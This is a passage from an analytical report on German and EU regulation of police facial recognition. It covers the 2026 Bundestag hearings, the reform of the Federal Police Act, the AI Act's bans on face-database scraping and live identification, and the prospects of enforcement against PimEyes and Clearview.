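Eight experts discussed the bills in the Bundestag's interior committee on 21 September 2026. According to *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Köver, 2026), almost all of them, apart from the police representatives, wanted changes, and some wanted the new powers removed altogether.

Martina Link, vice-president of the BKA, a federal police force, welcomed the fact that the bills do not prescribe a particular technology. She said police could use outside providers such as PimEyes and would not have to collect and store the images themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Köver objects that these providers break the same rule. Either way, the suggestion is awkward, because less than a year earlier the Hamburg authority had closed its PimEyes case on the assumption that the company was acting unlawfully but was out of reach.

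Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP defended the bills, saying they separate public material from protected private communication and allow access to sensitive data only for a specific reason and under certain conditions. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch replied, in effect, that these conditions come too late, because people would have to assume that their faces and voices were already in a database before the police searched for anyone. She said the deletion duties in the bills would achieve nothing, and she feared that some people would withdraw from public life as a result.

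Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, argued that the Constitutional Court's rulings on video surveillance and number plates, on which the government relies, do not carry over to searching the internet for faces. He also considered the bills' thresholds and procedural safeguards insufficient. The DSK had used the number plate rulings in 2017 to show that police need at least a clear law, but the rulings do not show that any clear law is enough. An internet search can reach anyone who has ever appeared in an online photo, while a number plate search covers the cars that pass a checkpoint.

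The three bills were still in committee at the time of the hearing. No final vote on them is known as of early December 2026.

### Live matching becomes law

Live camera matching moved faster, through a separate bill to modernise the Federal Police Act. Most of the Act dates from 1994, and the government wanted to adapt it to the force's growing importance, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026). In July 2026 the coalition parties added a power to compare live surveillance camera images biometrically, *Bundespolizei soll biometrische Gesichtserkennung erhalten* (2026) reported. The Social Democrats' parliamentary group presented the reform as a way to make railway stations safer with modern technology in *Das Bundespolizeigesetz bekommt einen lange überfälligen Modernisierungsschub* (2026).

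The Bundestag voted for the bill on 10 July but had to repeat the vote because of a mishap. On 25 September, two days after the DSK had asked legislators to reconsider, the bill won the necessary absolute majority, and the Bundesrat also approved it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). In November the Bundestag also passed the intelligence services reform that the DSK had criticised, Express reported in *Geheimdienste erhalten mehr Befugnisse*.

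Once the new Act is in force, the DSK can therefore no longer argue that no law authorises the Federal Police to use facial recognition. It will have to argue that the law is too broad, and only the Constitutional Court can strike down a federal statute on that ground.

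## The EU AI Act's biometric bans and the German contribution

The Federal Police's new power to match faces on live camera images must also comply with EU law. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has banned some uses of facial recognition since February 2025 and restricts others. One ban describes almost exactly how Clearview and PimEyes build their face databases. German regulators and activists had objected to such databases for years, but the evidence that they shaped the ban is mostly circumstantial.

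### What the Act bans and what it restricts

Article 5(1)(e) bans marketing, putting into service or using "AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases" through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or surveillance footage. The ban has no exception for the police. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording.

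The ban applies to building or enlarging a database of faces. It does not cover voices or mention searching an existing database. A company that stopped crawling before February 2025 and only kept its old database would arguably not violate the ban, but it would still have to answer to the data protection authorities because the AI Act does not affect the GDPR.

Live identification is subject to a ban with exceptions. Under Article 5(1)(h), police may use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces only if this is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

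- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence listed in an annex to the Act, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are seeking. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although registration can wait in urgent cases. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance and limit its duration, location and the people it targets. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete everything.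 They must also notify the data protection authority of each use. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. This partly addresses the DSK's concern that officers may accept a match too quickly.

A member state can use these exceptions only if it passes its own law with detailed rules, and the reformed Federal Police Act will have to meet that standard. This gives critics of the reform a legal argument besides the constitutional one, since any German court must set aside a national rule that conflicts with EU law.

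The live-identification ban does not cover shops or football stadiums that scan visitors' faces for their own purposes, which fall under the GDPR's biometric rules instead. The AI Act as a whole does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so it does little to limit the intelligence services' new powers.

The Act restricts retrospective identification, in which police search recordings after the event, but does not ban it. Article 26(10) requires police to get approval from a court or another authority, within 48 hours at the latest, when they use such a system to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. The article also forbids untargeted use with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

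The exception for a first identification covers the most common reason to use the technology, which is that the police have a picture of someone committing a crime and want a name. Hahn (2025) concludes in her law dissertation on such searches, *Automatisierte Gesichtserkennung in der Strafverfolgung*, that the Act requires no approval for them, sets no real substantive conditions and gives the people affected hardly any rights. She also finds no legal basis for them in German criminal procedure, which supports the DSK's position, and recommends a separate provision.

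*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 without changing the rules on scraping or live identification. It added bans on AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, in force since 2 December. The important change for facial recognition is that it delayed the section containing Article 26, which will apply to retrospective identification only from 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. In the meantime, police using these systems are bound mainly by national law and the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement.

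### How German work could have reached the law

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, included a ban on live identification by police, with three exceptions much like today's, but no ban on scraping. The European Parliament added the scraping ban in the negotiating position it adopted on 14 June 2023. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online.

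The German commissioners adopted their resolutions on face templates and camera surveillance in 2014 and 2017, early enough to affect the Commission's thinking on the AI Act. The 2017 resolution resembles the Act's approach to live identification, since the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) demanded a precise law with strict conditions rather than a permanent ban. But lawyers trained in European fundamental rights could easily have arrived at that approach independently. The resolution of September 2024 came too late to shape the Act. In that resolution, the DSK cites the finished Act and tells German legislators to respect its limits, so in this case the Act influenced the German authorities.

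During the negotiations, the German authorities' main official channel was the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Germany has a seat. In June 2021 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the Commission's draft, calling for a general ban on AI that automatically recognises people's faces, voices, gait or other features in public spaces. This went well beyond what the DSK had demanded in 2017. It also went further than the legislators, who kept the exceptions for the police.

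The EDPB's guidelines on police facial recognition are a more plausible source for the scraping ban. The draft came out in May 2022 and the final version in April 2023, two months before Parliament's vote. The EDPB wanted to ban, among other practices, police work that relies on a database filled by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet. German authorities could have pressed for this, and Hamburg had more experience with Clearview than most. But the guidelines are a joint text of European national authorities and cannot show which authority contributed what.

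Parliament had its own reasons to be interested in Clearview. Some of its members asked the EDPB about the company in 2020, and that June, seven months before the Hamburg letter, the EDPB replied that police use of such a service would probably be incompatible with EU data protection law. In October 2021 Parliament passed a resolution on AI in criminal justice that named Clearview and called for a ban on police use of private face databases. That resolution is the clearest forerunner of the scraping ban, and Köver also credits Parliament with pushing particularly hard for the ban.

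The most visible link to Hamburg is Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European civil society groups that demanded a ban on biometric mass surveillance while the EU was drafting the Act. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, credits Matthias Marx with launching the campaign, though the campaign describes itself as a movement led by organisations across Europe, including the Chaos Computer Club. Its petition, a European Citizens' Initiative, ended in 2022 well short of the million signatures it needed.

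The campaign used Marx's case as publicity. Reclaim Your Face's *How he reclaimed his face from ClearviewAI*, an article by the CCC, says that the Hamburg authority had declared Clearview's photo database illegal in the EU and that Europeans now had a precedent to rely on. This overstates what the authority did, which was to send a consultation letter about one man's template. The same page lists four members of the European Parliament as supporters, including the German Patrick Breyer, so the case could reach people who could vote on amendments, but this does not show that it changed any votes or the wording of the law.

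The article also criticizes Hamburg for taking no action on the collected photos, and calls for decisions that make the harvesting itself illegal. Article 5(1)(e) is closer to this demand than to the Hamburg letter. The Hamburg authority objected to a template computed without consent, while the EU banned a way of building databases, with no exception for consent. If the Hamburg case did influence the legislators, campaigners may have found its gaps as useful as its findings.

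Other regulators also offer an indirect route. In May 2021, noyb, Privacy International and two other organisations filed complaints against Clearview in five countries, according to noyb's *Clearview AI data use deemed illegal in Austria, however no fine issued*. Fortune (2021) reported that they hoped for a coordinated response. It also mentioned the Hamburg case as an earlier "order" against the company. The complaints led to fines in France, Italy, Greece and Britain and to the Austrian deletion order.

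The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, considers the scraping ban consistent with such decisions and cites the large fines several authorities imposed on Clearview between 2022 and 2024. Hamburg imposed none of them, and the Dutch fine of 2024 came after the political deal. The ban's consistency with the earlier fines does not show that they caused it.

A direct link between the Hamburg case and the AI Act therefore remains unproven. An amendment citing the consultation letter would establish one, as would minutes showing that German members proposed the EDPB's wording on scraping. On the present evidence, Hamburg was one of several early cases that made Clearview a familiar example in Brussels, and Parliament would probably have taken up the subject without it.

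### Does the ban reach PimEyes and Clearview?

The AI Act applies to foreign companies that put AI systems on the EU market, or whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. PimEyes sells subscriptions in Germany, so it can hardly claim to be outside the Act's territory. The ban covers companies that use the database-building software themselves, even if, as PimEyes could argue, their customers get only a search function. PimEyes's search results come from the database that such software builds. Köver thinks PimEyes very probably relies on the banned technology, and suggests the regulator could start by demanding documents to settle the question.

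The AI Act is harder to apply to Clearview. The company says it has no customers in the EU, and if that is true, probably no one there uses its output. The Act also has no rule as clear as the GDPR's on monitoring people in Europe. The scraping ban would probably stop Clearview from selling to European police forces, but it may not stop the company from collecting images of European faces for American police.

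The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, enforces the ban in Germany. The government gave it this role only in summer 2026, around a year and a half after the ban took effect. The agency's page *Prohibited practices* says that each case needs an individual assessment and that the European Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding. The Commission published those guidelines, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), two days after the ban took effect.

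By October 2026 the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes. It can open an investigation without a complaint, but it told Köver that it would not comment on planned or current proceedings. It may therefore be working on a case, though by early December it had announced no measure against PimEyes.

The agency can threaten higher fines than a data protection authority. The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. But a higher maximum does not make it easier to collect money from a company in Dubai that ignores letters. Staffing may also limit what the agency can do. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, cites the newspaper Tagesspiegel as reporting more than 40 new posts for the agency's AI duties. Since December, those duties have included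 the new bans on sexual deepfakes.

The July 2026 amendments could help the two kinds of regulator work together. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can now obtain documents through the agency supervising the AI Act, and both sides must assist each other. If the Federal Network Agency found out who runs PimEyes' servers or handles its payments, the Hamburg authority could use that information to issue its own orders. This would be especially useful if Marx wins his lawsuit.

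### Can police search the internet without a banned database?

The ban also creates a problem for the federal government's plans for internet matching, which needs templates of faces from across the web. The BKA already compares faces with pictures in police records, which requires no scraping, but those records do not include everyone who has a photo online.

The clearest official answer is still Martina Link's suggestion that the police use outside providers instead of building their own database. The ban's wording gives her some support, because read literally it covers only creating or expanding a database, and a police officer who uploads a photo to PimEyes is searching one.

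I don't find this convincing as a basis for a law.

The provider still has to keep scraping for the service to stay useful, and regular police contracts would help pay for that. The police would also have to justify their own searches under data protection law, and the EDPB has already said that using indiscriminately scraped databases should be prohibited. It would be odd for the BKA to buy searches from PimEyes when another federal agency, the Federal Network Agency, is supposed to stop the company. If the Federal Network Agency succeeded, the BKA would lose its supplier.

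The Bundestag's research service and an expert opinion commissioned by AlgorithmWatch both concluded that the planned kind of photo search is impossible without such a database, according to Köver's report from the hearing. AlgorithmWatch's Pia Sombetzki told the committee that the bills were incompatible with the German constitution and European law.

"Impossible" may be slightly too strong technically. Police software could visit web pages afresh for every search, compare each face with the suspect's and delete the templates at once, much as the 2014 resolution allowed for tagging photos. It is debatable whether such a temporary collection counts as a database. The practical obstacle is scale. Even at 10,000 pictures a second, searching a billion would take about 28 hours, and the software would have to start again for the next suspect. The critics are right about any service that, like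 PimEyes, returns results within seconds.

A smaller search would be easier to defend. If investigators had reason to think that a suspect belonged to a certain football club or had attended a certain demonstration, they could collect public pictures connected with it and run the comparison on those alone. Article 5(1)(e) would not prohibit such targeted scraping, although the police would still need a proper legal basis for measuring the faces of other people in the pictures. Voice matching, which the bills also allow, would fall outside the scraping ban even on a large scale, because the ban covers only facial images.
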